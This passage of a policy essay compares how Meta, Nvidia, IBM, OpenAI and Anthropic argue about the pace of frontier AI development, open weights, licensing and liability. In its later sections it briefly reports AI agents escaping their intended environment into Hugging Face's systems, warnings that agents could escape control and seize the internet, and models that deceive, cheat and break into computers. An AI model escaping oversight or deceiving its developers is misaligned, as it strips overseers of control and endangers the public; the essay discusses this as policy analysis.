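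Developers who have downloaded Llama's open weights can keep running the model whatever Meta does. If they pay for access to a closed Muse model instead, Meta sets the price and decides whether they can use it. Meta has complained of depending on Apple in much the same way.

### Would wide access keep power spread out?

On July 28, 2026, Zuckerberg wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the defining question about superintelligence was "who will have access to it". The Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) summarized his answer as empowering individuals instead of centralizing control. Two weeks later, he told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks others were discussing.

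In the August essay, Zuckerberg explains the idea using the example of a lawyer. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases without deserving to. If everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. He applies the same reasoning to computer security and business, and then to AI itself. Many agents with different owners and goals would check one another, so no single system could take over.

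Zuckerberg thinks the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to keep "training powerful models and keeping them for themselves". This fear is reasonable, and Amodei shares some of it. A lab that used its best model only internally could gain a large lead while the public knew little about it. Rules that delay release but not development would lengthen the time between a lab building a model and the public getting it. Slower development would shorten that time without requiring anyone to release a model before it was safe, so the danger of secrecy is not a reason to oppose slowing down.

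The lawyer example works because a court has a judge and two sides with similar tasks. In computer security, an attacker needs to find only one weakness while a defender must fix them all, although defenders can search their own systems first. In biology, the two sides' tasks differ even more. An AI system might help one person design a pathogen in weeks, but giving everyone else the same system would not manufacture or distribute a vaccine.

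Zuckerberg replies that defenders will have more computing power than criminals and will get more intelligence out of the same models. That may well be true of governments and large companies, but it also means that power depends on computing as well as on access to models. Meta plans to offer a free service to billions of people and to auction extra computing power. A corporation could buy thousands of times as much as a shopkeeper, so large buyers would still be far ahead even if a model were widely shared.

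He sees a version of this problem in recursive self-improvement. He wrote that a self-improving system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of electricity, and so outweigh everyone else while using a small part of the world's computing power. He proposes that Meta and other companies build enough capacity to stay competitive while committing "the significant majority" of it to people's own goals.

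Giving the public most of the hardware might not give it most of the effective computing power. Suppose a lab gives 10% of its computing power to a self-improving system and 90% to the public. If the system becomes 100 times as efficient, it has about 11 times as much effective computing power as all the lab's users together. The public would keep its majority only if the lab quickly gave users the same improvements and the system that invented them did not withhold any.

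Wide access also leaves a lot of power with Meta, which would own the data centers and decide who could use its closed models. Zuckerberg acknowledged that he should not be the sole decision-maker. He announced that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. This is a check on his power if the directors are willing to block a product, but it is weakened by his control of most of the shareholder votes, since he could replace directors who disagreed with him. The review also covers only releases, so by itself it would not limit what Meta trains or uses internally.

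### The cost of waiting

In *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg predicted that superintelligence would help humanity "accelerate our pace of progress". The 2026 essay describes the benefits in more detail, including new drugs, expert tutoring for every student, and small businesses that could do the work of large ones. If those benefits are coming, a slower release would postpone them.

Many of Zuckerberg's examples don't need a more powerful model, however. His agent already monitors his sleep, gives him feedback while he exercises, and plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter. Meta could bring such services to more people while frontier development slowed down. Amodei made a similar point at a Salesforce conference on September 15, when he said that companies were using perhaps 5% or 10% of the value they could get from AI even if it stopped improving (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026,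 *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

The argument is stronger for medical research, where a more capable model might find a treatment that existing ones can't. About 5 million people die each month. If delaying AI development by a month postponed advances that would have prevented 1% of those deaths, 50,000 more people would die. The delay would still save more lives than were lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 160,000. So the case for delay also depends on whether researchers would use the extra month to make AI safer, and how dangerous the next model would otherwise be.

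New treatments also need trials and regulatory approval. Zuckerberg asked for faster approval because trials and regulators will have to keep up with AI's discoveries. If trials take years, training a model a month faster may bring few patients their treatment a month earlier.

Zuckerberg was more concerned with what Meta could lose when he spoke on the *Access* podcast in September 2025. He said it would be very unfortunate if Meta misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that the risk of building too slowly was higher. If superintelligence was possible in three years and Meta had planned its data centers for five, it would be in a bad position for what he expected to be the most important new technology. Like Pichai's argument in 2024, this one is about the risk of losing a competition, and it gives a company a reason to spend quickly whether or not the public benefits.

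Zuckerberg accepts some delays. He wrote in the August essay that slowing American releases "even by a month" could give foreign developers the lead, but that taking more time to reduce risks might be safer when American labs were more than a few months ahead. Instead of a fixed review period, he proposes that labs give the government unfinished versions of new models, along with engineers who can use them to find and fix weaknesses in important systems. That could protect hospitals and power grids without delaying a release. It would also give the government access to new models before the public, although Zuckerberg lists government tyranny among the risks of AI.

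### Do labs already have enough reason to be careful?

Zuckerberg's September post mostly argued that labs have strong incentives to make their models behave. "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them," he wrote. According to Huamani, Zuckerberg also cited the "significant liability" that labs face if their models cause harm. He thinks each lab can and should choose a safe pace for itself. According to Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026), he also said companies could pause development over safety concerns.

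He offered Meta as an example, saying it had delayed its Muse agent, which it launched that month, over safety and security concerns. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he wrote. If his account is right, the delay shows that a company can slow down alone when it expects customers to care. People are likely to notice if an agent that handles their shopping makes bad purchases or leaks their data.

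Customers have much less reason to object when an agent harms someone else than when it harms them. A customer planning a fraud also wants an agent that follows instructions. Zuckerberg defines alignment as agents sharing "a person's goals and values, not our company's", within legal and safety limits. Customer demand can lead companies to build agents that serve their users, but it gives them little reason to set those limits. It also has little effect on a model that a lab uses only internally, because customers never see it.

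In the August essay he went further, writing that if billions of people were using and scrutinizing personal agents, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". Wide use would reveal many faults, but people use products every day without being able to tell whether they are safe. A model might also behave well when planning dinner but badly when controlling a company's computers.

Liability deters a company only if it expects to bear enough of the harm, which in the two-firm example meant a loss of more than 750 instead of 200. Meta's advertising profits would let it pay damages that would bankrupt a start-up, so the argument is stronger for Meta than for much of the industry. But even Meta could not pay for a disaster that killed millions of people.

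Zuckerberg's other proposals would make liability harder to enforce. If someone used an altered copy of an open model in a cyberattack, the victim might never learn which model it was or who altered it. Zuckerberg has also promised a private mode in which even Meta can't see what a person's agent is doing. That would protect users from Meta and the state, but it would leave victims with less evidence. He also wants labs to help the police identify criminals who misuse their systems, and the private mode would make that harder for Meta.

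His account of competition raises another difficulty. In August he wrote that any lab that did not let its AI direct a substantial amount of computing power toward improving itself would "inherently fall behind". In September he wrote that every lab had "the ability to take its own actions" to train its models safely. A lab that is willing to fall behind can do this, but if his August claim is right, labs have a strong reason not to.

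Zuckerberg partly allowed for this, writing in August that labs "should coordinate and adjust appropriately" if a self-improving system showed any sign of harmful behavior. He and Amodei may disagree mainly about timing. Amodei wants to set up ways to coordinate before the danger is obvious, while Zuckerberg would wait for a sign of it. Waiting avoids unnecessary delays, but competitors that have never agreed on how to slow down might find it very hard to agree in an emergency.

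Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence lab, signed the employees' letter on pacing in July. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) includes his comment that AI will bring "unprecedented social and safety risks". The signers wrote that every company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Zuckerberg argued nearly the opposite in September. The letter asked only for tools that would make a slowdown possible, so Zhao could support it and still agree with Zuckerberg that Meta should keep going for now.

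Meta also had a legal reason to stay out. *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs in an antitrust suit against four of Meta's rivals are making much the same argument as Zuckerberg about competition and liability. A company that publicly refuses to coordinate is harder to accuse of conspiring with its competitors. But Zuckerberg had been making parts of this argument for two years, so the refusal was not just a legal precaution.

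A company's refusal to join a slowdown does more damage if its models are more advanced. The headline of Forlini (2026), in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, overstated this damage with its claim that Meta's most capable models, introduced in October, would "kill any hopes" of pacing. In Gan's model of three labs, one lab slowing down alone still produced 27% of the safety gain from a common rule. Meta was also still behind the leader. In November the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Muse Wonder (not the stronger Full version) at 44 on its Intelligence Index, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. If Meta closed that gap, the leading labs would find it much harder to justify slowing down without Meta.

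### Jensen Huang and the open-weights letter

Zuckerberg's nearest ally is Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia. At the same Salesforce conference where Amodei spoke, Huang said companies should pause if they notice that their product isn't safe, and otherwise "run as fast as they can". He called speed versus safety "a false choice", Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. He also said market forces were already at work and "we don't need any new laws".

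Speed and safety can be compatible when safety work makes a product more reliable and therefore easier to sell. They can also conflict, as they did when Meta held back its agent. A company can pause only for dangers it notices, so Huang's rule would work for a model that failed its tests, but not for one that passed because the tests were poor or rushed.

Huang's position also suits Nvidia's chip business, and Shepard (2026) pointed out that open models could increase its sales by spreading the use of AI.

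On July 24, 2026, Huang shared the letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" in his first post on X. The post drew more than 11 million views, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* (2026). Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed 25 original signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral. By the next day there were 32, including OpenAI, Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported. By August 3, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270, including Google, Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

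The signers argue that open models let organizations control their own data, choose cheaper models for ordinary tasks and avoid depending on one supplier. They say that criminals can breach or misuse closed models too, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". They admit that once a developer releases weights, it can't control them, and that altered versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that any restrictions should respond to "real and demonstrated harms".

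This is a good reason not to ban every open model, since most add little danger, but it is weaker for the most capable ones. Waiting for demonstrated harm suits products that a company can withdraw, and the signers accept that developers can't withdraw published weights.

The letter also defends distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Zuckerberg took the same position in August, writing that people should be free to learn from anything they can observe. Distillation helps companies that are behind, including Meta, catch up with the leaders at lower cost. When Anthropic is involved, its model is usually the one being distilled. Three days after the letter, Amodei called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations" but wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*.

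The long list of signatories is evidence of wide support for open weights, but it doesn't show that those companies agree with Huang and Zuckerberg about speed. OpenAI signed the letter and publicly supported the employees' statement on pacing four days after its release. Musk wrote that Huang's post had his "full support", and in September he reposted Amodei's plan for slower development with the words "Dario is right."

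## Why does IBM argue for faster deployment?

IBM signed the July 2026 letter on open weights alongside Nvidia and Meta, but it mainly wants businesses to adopt AI faster. It trains no frontier models and sells software and advice that help other businesses use AI. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, mostly urges those businesses to get more out of existing models. The company wants governments to regulate risky uses of AI and to let developers build models without a license.

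### Precision regulation

IBM calls this approach "precision regulation". *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* set it out in January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT. Under the proposal, a company would first estimate how much harm an AI system could do, given its purpose, how much it does without human involvement and how heavily people rely on it. Riskier systems would need a detailed assessment that outsiders could audit. IBM also asked companies to appoint a lead official for AI ethics, tell people when they are dealing with AI, explain important decisions and test for bias.

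Christina Montgomery made this argument to the US Senate in May 2023, comparing AI to a wrench that people can use to assemble a desk or build an airplane (Montgomery, 2023, *Testimony of Christina Montgomery*). Desks and airplanes have different rules because people use them differently, and the wrench has little effect on those rules. She said it would be "a serious error" to regulate generative AI apart from its applications.

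IBM's Montgomery, Rossi and New, in *What policymakers need to know about foundation models*, wanted rules to focus on deployers, the organizations that put AI systems to use, because deployers know what the systems are used for. A bank knows that its software is judging mortgage applicants and can check whether it unfairly rejects one group, while the developer of the underlying model may not know that the bank exists. Rules for deployers also last longer, because a discriminatory loan decision is equally wrong whether it comes from a simple formula or a chatbot.

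At the same hearing, Sam Altman suggested that the government consider licensing and testing models above a certain capability level, according to Akin Gump (2023), a law firm. IBM rejected licensing. In a policy statement that September, Krishna wrote that licensing would raise costs, put small and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and risk "a form of regulatory capture". An IBM official was still making the same case in April 2025, the Daily Tribune (2025) reported.

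Whether licensing would entrench the largest companies depends on who needs a license. If the rule covered only frontier models, a start-up building a medical chatbot on someone else's model would be exempt. But a fixed computing-power threshold would cover more developers as computing got cheaper, unless the government kept raising it.

Krishna compared AI to semiconductors, writing that "we have never licensed the invention of new chips". The comparison only partly supports his case. Nobody needs a license to design a chip, but since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of chips above certain performance levels, even when the buyer intends a harmless use. So governments do sometimes regulate a general-purpose technology according to how powerful it is.

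IBM has also made exceptions of its own. Montgomery asked Congress to require developers to disclose how they built a model, how well it performs and what data they used to train it. That rule would apply to developers regardless of how the model was used.

### Who should pay when AI causes harm?

In his September 2023 statement, Krishna also asked governments to hold both creators and deployers of AI liable for harm. In a Politico interview that year, reposted as *IBM CEO: Washington should hold tech firms accountable for AI*, he joked that this position probably didn't make him very popular. He accepted that IBM would face some legal risk too, but thought it was limited, partly because IBM mainly builds models for other companies.

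The details of IBM's position are milder. Montgomery (2023) told senators in *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* that AI did not need a new liability framework. She wanted government agencies to enforce AI rules and federal law to override similar state laws. People harmed by AI could still sue under existing law, but not under the new rules. The 2020 paper had even suggested shielding companies from some liability if they met recognized standards.

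Existing law might deter a company from selling a biased hiring tool, because the victims and the employer are easy to identify. It is much less likely to deter a company from risking a catastrophe whose cause is hard to trace.

### The AI Alliance

On December 5, 2023, IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open development of AI. Its more than 50 founding members and collaborators included the chip makers AMD and Intel, the software company Oracle, Hugging Face, NASA, the physics laboratory CERN and universities on several continents. Maginative's *IBM and Meta Form The AI Alliance* pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were missing. *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance* (Weiss, 2023) described the group as a challenge to the dominant AI companies.

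The AI Alliance's founders presented openness as a way to gain speed and safety. Their announcement, quoted by SVC Online, predicted that sharing information would help the community "innovate faster and more inclusively" and find and reduce risks before releasing a product. Business Insider India's *IBM, Meta launch AI Alliance to build open, responsible AI* (2023) listed safety, security, scientific rigor and economic competitiveness among the alliance's aims.

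It is good to find risks before release, and a university can help only if it has access to the model. But a developer that gives access by publishing the weights has already released the model. Sharing helps most when outsiders get access early, while the developer can still decide against release.

In 2023, most of the alliance's founders wanted to use AI, study it or sell equipment for it, and few had a leading closed model to protect. By August 2026, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Nvidia had all signed the open-weights letter. Meta, IBM's most important partner in the alliance, had started selling access to closed models, so it no longer had the same business reason to keep its best work open.

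### DeepSeek and the case for small models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model that performed almost as well as the leading American ones. In *IBM CEO: DeepSeek proved us right*, Krishna (2025) pointed to reports that DeepSeek had trained the model with about 2,000 Nvidia chips for around $6 million, when many people had assumed such a model would cost more than $1 billion. He took this as proof that smaller, efficient models could do useful work. He wrote that IBM's own specialized models had cut the cost of running AI by up to 30 times.

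The $6 million estimate covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments, so DeepSeek's total cost was higher. Krishna's broader point has held up better. In September 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* estimated that open models were about four months behind closed ones. It found that both kinds could do tasks that would take a person less than eight hours. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, promotes open software and may have underestimated the gap, but even an eight-month gap would matter little to a company that wants to summarize contracts.

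Krishna also wrote that he did not believe AGI was "around the corner". That doubt is harder to defend after a year in which AI solved famous open problems in mathematics. It matters to his argument because rules for particular uses may be enough if AI will remain a useful business tool for decades, but governments also have to consider rules for the models themselves if AI might soon exceed human ability in most fields.

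In the same article, he wrote that "the answer isn't restricting progress" when discussing how to stop a handful of companies or countries from controlling AI. He wanted universities, companies and civil society to build AI together. The article appeared 19 months before Amodei published his plan for pacing, so it was not a reply to that plan.

### A "Goldilocks" level of regulation

By spring 2026 the US government was examining advanced models for national security risks. On May 5 (the date given by PYMNTS), Krishna told Fox Business that Washington needed to find the "Goldilocks middle" between too many rules and too few. Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground* paraphrased him as emphasizing that speed was the only way to win, but his quoted words were more moderate. He said security reviews would serve everybody well if officials reached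 a judgment "within a few days or a few weeks", and that "a bloated bureaucracy" would not help the country win the AI race.

A White House official had floated a much stricter system, modeled on how the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reported that the technology industry and other parts of the White House resisted the idea. The order that President Trump issued in early June instead set up voluntary testing of advanced models, with a 30-day window before release. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) quoted a clause that rules out reading the order as creating a mandatory license.

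IBM CEO Arvind Krishna endorsed President Trump's executive order on AI on June 3, in an interview covered by Axios' *IBM CEO backs Trump's narrowed AI executive order* (2026). He said that innovation "has to carry on", but that the government should be able to step in when it has evidence that something may be too dangerous, according to CEOInterviews' *Arvind Krishna on AI regulation*.

This goes beyond regulating uses, because the government would choose which models to test by how advanced they are, and would test them before release, when nobody yet knows everything customers will do with them. Krishna had not changed his mind about licensing, but he had accepted that some models deserve attention because of what they can do.

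A voluntary system has a gap, because a developer with a worrying model can decline the test. Krishna replied that the order was "voluntary, but like not quite voluntary", because the government could refuse to buy from companies that did not cooperate (CEOInterviews, *Arvind Krishna on AI executive order*). That would put real pressure on a company with large government contracts, but little on a foreign developer or on a lab that never planned to sell the model.

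### Krishna's case against rationing AI

Krishna (2026) made his most direct argument for faster adoption in *IBM CEO: rationing AI is a slow way to lose*, published in Fortune on November 5. He wrote that the world would, for the first time, spend more that year on running AI systems than on training them. Companies had responded to their bills by capping employees' use and reserving the most capable models for a few people. He thought they should make AI cheaper to run and keep using it.

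His first suggestion was to stop doing the same work twice. An AI agent reads about 600 words for every word it writes, and most of that reading is repetitive. IBM, Google and IBM's subsidiary Red Hat helped build free software that stores what a model has already read and sends each new request to the machine that holds it. On IBM's own systems, 98% of what the AI needed was already in storage. Together with other improvements, this let the same hardware do seven times as much work.

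He also advised companies to match the model to the task. In an IBM test of designing hardware for quantum error correction, an open-weight model produced a design with a 52-fold speedup for $26. A leading proprietary model achieved a 204-fold speedup for $299, which was about four times the speedup at about 11.5 times the cost.

Krishna recommended the open model for exploring hundreds of early ideas and the proprietary one for the final chip. For 300 early ideas, the open model would cost $7,800 and the proprietary one $89,700. For the final design, the proprietary model's extra $273 is trivial next to the cost of making a chip. This was one task on IBM's systems, so the cost ratio may be very different elsewhere. The example also shows why companies will keep paying for frontier models even if they use them for a small share of their work.

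Limits on AI use can also serve purposes that Krishna's article mostly leaves aside. For example, a company may want to slow down until it knows which agents can reach its customers' data. In an IBM survey reported in EconoTimes' *IBM CEO Says Open-Weight Models Could Handle 80% of All Tokens* (2026), 77% of technology executives said adoption was moving faster than governance. Krishna proposes software that controls what agents can see and do, which is sensible if a company installs it before expanding its use of agents.

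Later that month, he predicted that open-weight models would process 80% of all tokens within three to five years. EconoTimes, relaying an interview with the Indian broadcaster NDTV, noted that the forecast was about usage, not revenue. If a million tokens cost $1 from an open model and $10 from a proprietary one, the 20% of tokens processed by proprietary models would still bring in 71% of the revenue.

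### IBM and the calls for a slowdown

Krishna's November article is about companies that limit their use of AI to save money. It is not a response to calls to slow frontier development, although its headline could give that impression. A company could follow all of his advice without anyone training a more capable model.

ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reported Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, and within days Abril (2026), in *Anthropic CEO renews call for AI slowdown as Nvidia’s urges acceleration*, reported Jensen Huang's opposite view. IBM does not appear to have replied publicly to the calls for a slowdown by early December. The closest it has come is Montgomery's statement in 2023 that a six-month pause was unnecessary because "these systems are within our control today". She was talking about the models of that time, so it would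 be unfair to treat her remark as IBM's judgment of the models of 2026.

IBM has little need to take a side, because a limit on training frontier models would not directly restrict its work. Its financial interest is in adoption. *In The Age Of AI, ‘Who Do You Want To Trust?’* (Millward, 2026) reports that the company's AI business had more than $4 billion in annual recurring revenue in the first quarter of 2026. A note at the top of Krishna's Fortune article disclosed that IBM sells the kind of software he was recommending. A business that runs several open models on its own computers needs software to manage them, and IBM wants to sell it that software.

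Rapid progress at the frontier can hurt IBM. In July 2026 Krishna warned investors about a weak quarter, and the shares fell more than 25%. Some customers had delayed projects so they could buy data center equipment before prices rose, and others had been "distracted" by reports of what a new Anthropic model could do in computer security, according to *IBM CEO's Letter To Investors Spoke To Deeply Held Leadership Principle* (Millward, 2026). Caixin (2026), a Chinese business publication, reported that AI was also eating into IBM's consulting business.

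If frontier models improved more slowly, IBM's customers might have fewer reasons to put off buying. But IBM also benefits when open models improve, and their progress tends to follow that of closed models. IBM could therefore gain or lose commercially from a slower pace, but it has a clear commercial interest in faster adoption.

### Dangers that arise before anyone uses a model

Rules on uses work best when a known organization uses AI for a known purpose. They are much weaker against the danger Amodei described in September. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* reported his warning that large numbers of AI agents could escape human control and seize the internet, perhaps within six months. Such agents could escape while a lab was still training or testing them.

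Something similar had already happened on a small scale when OpenAI's agents got out of their intended environment and into Hugging Face's systems. A rule about lending or hiring would not have applied to the agents. Montgomery's comparison to a wrench also fails for an AI system that can act on its own, because a wrench stays where a worker puts it down.

IBM could extend its approach by treating AI research inside a lab as a high-risk use. Governments already regulate laboratories this way when they handle dangerous pathogens, whatever the researchers hope to make. A system that writes the code for its successor with little supervision would rate as high-risk under the 2020 paper's test, which considers possible harm and the level of automation. But inspectors would need to know what an AI lab was building long before it had a product, and could end up with much of the power over developers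 that IBM opposes.

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed a rule that starts even earlier. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* (2026) reported that in November he urged competing labs to agree on safety thresholds tied to a model's performance in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The measure is perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Labs can calculate it before anyone deploys the model, but it is only a rough guide to danger, and labs would have to test on the same text for their scores to be comparable.

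IBM's argument is also weak on deliberate misuse, because a criminal who downloads an open-weight model becomes its deployer and will ignore the rules for deployers. IBM supports open weights and opposes licenses for developers, which leaves the government few chances to prevent harm from a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. Misuse is a much smaller problem with the banks and hospitals that IBM mostly serves, since regulators know who they are and can punish them.

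### Does faster adoption speed up the frontier?

Krishna's advice shows that AI adoption can grow without more capable models. Most of the savings he promises would not need a better model, which supports Amodei's remark that companies have used only a small part of what existing AI offers. Krishna has not concluded that companies would therefore lose less if frontier development slowed.

Faster adoption may still speed up frontier development, because customers' payments help fund the labs' next models. The effect depends on whose models businesses adopt. A company that moves its routine work to an open model on its own computers pays the frontier labs less. But if total token use grew tenfold in five years and Krishna's forecast came true, proprietary models would still process twice as many tokens as all models do today.

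Cheap open models could also make the labs hurry. A lab's model must stay clearly better for the lab to charge $299 for a task that an open model does for $26. If open models are four months behind, the lab has about four months to build something worth the higher price. Chip makers would be under less pressure. Hindustan Times' *Open-weight AI won’t crimp demand for picks and shovels* (2026) predicted that some of the boom's biggest winners would profit whether or not open models spread.

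Greater efficiency has a similar side effect. The software that lets the same chips do seven times as much work is free for anyone to use, including frontier labs. A lab that needed fewer chips to serve its customers could use the spare chips for research. A limit on frontier development would therefore have to cover how labs use their computing power as well as how much they buy.

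## Why do OpenAI and Anthropic build what they call dangerous?

OpenAI and Anthropic train frontier AI models, although the heads of both companies have warned that AI could cause human extinction. Both assume that others will build very powerful AI even if they don't. OpenAI argues that releasing AI in small steps gives society time to adapt. Anthropic argues that a careful company at the frontier can study the dangers and persuade its competitors to adopt better practices.

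### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was a young nonprofit. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI thought it had to be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI affected society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

A lab that builds AGI to make it safe also adds to the competition. OpenAI feared that the last stage of development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

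Such a promise could help, because teams in the 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman take fewer risks when they care less about losing. A lab that would be happy to see a careful rival win has little reason to neglect safety to win.

But OpenAI would decide whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to AGI. Its revenue chief attacked Anthropic in a 2026 memo to staff, which suggests that OpenAI does not expect to assist it. The trigger is also hard to apply when several labs are close together. In March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said he was 70% or 80% confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within two to four years. That comes near the Charter's trigger, but the clause applies only when a rival gets there first, and OpenAI could answer that it was just as close.

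Antitrust law may be another obstacle. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warns that fear of antitrust action may deter labs from cooperating on safety, even when the cooperation would be legal. A promise to stop competing is especially hard to defend. Smaller kinds of cooperation are easier. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic ran a pilot alignment evaluation together.

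In April, Altman's *Our principles* (2026) set out how OpenAI would operate but did not repeat the Charter's promise to step aside. Desmarais (2026) concluded in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That goes a little too far, because OpenAI had not withdrawn the Charter. A day after Altman's document appeared, Willison (2026) wrote in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that the Charter had not changed since at least March 2019.

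In a related promise, Altman said he expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. A company with investors could keep this promise more easily, since all the developers would wait together and none would have to drop out of the race. But it is also much vaguer, and it doesn't specify what would trigger the wait.

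### The case for gradual release

OpenAI made its fullest case for gradual release in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023). It argued that if AGI arrived suddenly, people might have only one chance to get it right. If a lab released a series of weaker systems first, users would find faults while the stakes were low, governments would have time to write rules, and the economy could adjust. OpenAI added that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so people could not plan for it well without using it.

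Altman traces the strategy to GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose weights OpenAI worried about publishing. He now calls that worry misplaced, but says it led OpenAI to discover "iterative deployment", its name for gradual release. OpenAI published GPT-2 in stages over several months and the wait did little harm, which shows that caution can have few downsides even when it turns out to be unnecessary.

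Gradual release helps society adapt only if there is enough time between the steps. Suppose a legislature needs two years to pass a law and a lab releases a better model every four months. By the time the law passes, the lab will have released six new models, and the public will have had plenty of warning but little chance to act on it. The steps also need to be small. A lab that uses its best models internally for a long time before releasing them gives the public a bigger jump in capability to adapt to.

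Release can also speed up competitors, as ChatGPT's launch did at Google. In the same essay, OpenAI wrote that it would "significantly change" its plans if the harms of release, including "accelerating an unsafe race", came to outweigh the benefits. It didn't explain how it would measure the effect on the race. Google and Microsoft had both announced competing chatbots earlier that month.

A defender of OpenAI could reply that the race was coming anyway, and that it was better to start while the models were weak because companies and governments then had several years to learn from small failures. This is a good argument if the early start didn't bring the later, more dangerous stage much closer. It probably did, because ChatGPT's success attracted much of the money that has since paid for larger models.

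Besides supporting gradual release, OpenAI's 2023 essay argued that a slower transition would be easier to make safe, and that labs would probably need to coordinate to slow down "at critical junctures". Altman repeated the idea three and a half years later, in September 2026, when he wrote that "we need to pace the frontier".

### Anthropic's founding argument

Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said they had been among the first to see that AI models improve predictably with more computing power and data. They concluded that the technology would be enormously important, and felt that OpenAI's leaders were not taking its dangers seriously. Amodei did not go into detail, and he was describing a competitor.

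Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the argument for building frontier models:

1. More computing power makes AI more capable, so AI could equal or exceed people at most intellectual tasks within about a decade.
2. Nobody knows how to make very powerful AI behave reliably, and competition may lead companies or countries to deploy it anyway.
3. Researchers need the most capable models to find out how to make such systems safe.
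4. A company that builds those models and puts safety first can do the research and quickly use the results in real products.

Anthropic has called its position "a calculated bet" and written that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", safety-focused labs should be at the frontier. A forum commenter, kouteiheika, quoted the passage in December 2025 and thought the real risk was that the rich and powerful would keep the technology for themselves.

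Anthropic gives several reasons for the third step. Some problems, such as a model deceiving its makers, may appear only in systems close to human-level ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which Anthropic trains a model to follow written principles. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, the evidence needed to convince people can come only from large models.

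This part of the argument has held up well. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei compared safety research on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Today's models can deceive, cheat and break into computers, so researchers can study those behaviors directly.

But the need for capable models doesn't explain why Anthropic has to lead. In its 2023 document, Anthropic warned against confining safety researchers to systems "far behind the frontier", but a lab a few months behind the leader could do most of the same work. The argument also gets weaker as models improve. Amodei wrote in September that current models are "an almost endless gold mine" for safety research, which is one of his reasons for pacing. If he is right, researchers can learn a lot before anyone builds a more capable model.

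The argument can turn commercial success into a safety goal. *The Checklist*, an essay by an Anthropic safety researcher on what the company must do to succeed at AI safety, starts with keeping up in capabilities. It warns that the safety work would suffer if Anthropic ran short of computing power or botched the training of a major model. That is true, but by this reasoning almost anything that helps Anthropic compete also counts as helping safety, so an outsider can't easily tell whether a decision is motivated by safety or commercial success.

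Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that research meant to improve safety might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It generally did not publish research on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up progress. It also trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Amodei said in 2025 that Anthropic had delayed the release by about six months, partly because it wasn't sure it wanted to "kick off a race". OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime. Anthropic's restraint may have postponed the race by a few months, at a real commercial cost, but could not prevent it.

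### When would Anthropic stop?

In a 2023 document, Anthropic considers the possibility that nobody can make very advanced AI safe. In that case, the company would gather evidence of this, "sound the alarm" and try to get the world's institutions to prevent the development of dangerous AI. If the problem were slightly less hopeless, Anthropic might work on safety while trying to halt AI progress. It warns that the signs of either situation may be sudden and hard to spot.

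Amodei made a related promise in November 2026. He believes people can build AI safely, and wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Neither statement specifies what evidence would be enough. OpenAI's Charter at least gave a probability and a timeframe. Without something similar, a company could always decide the problem was hard but still solvable.

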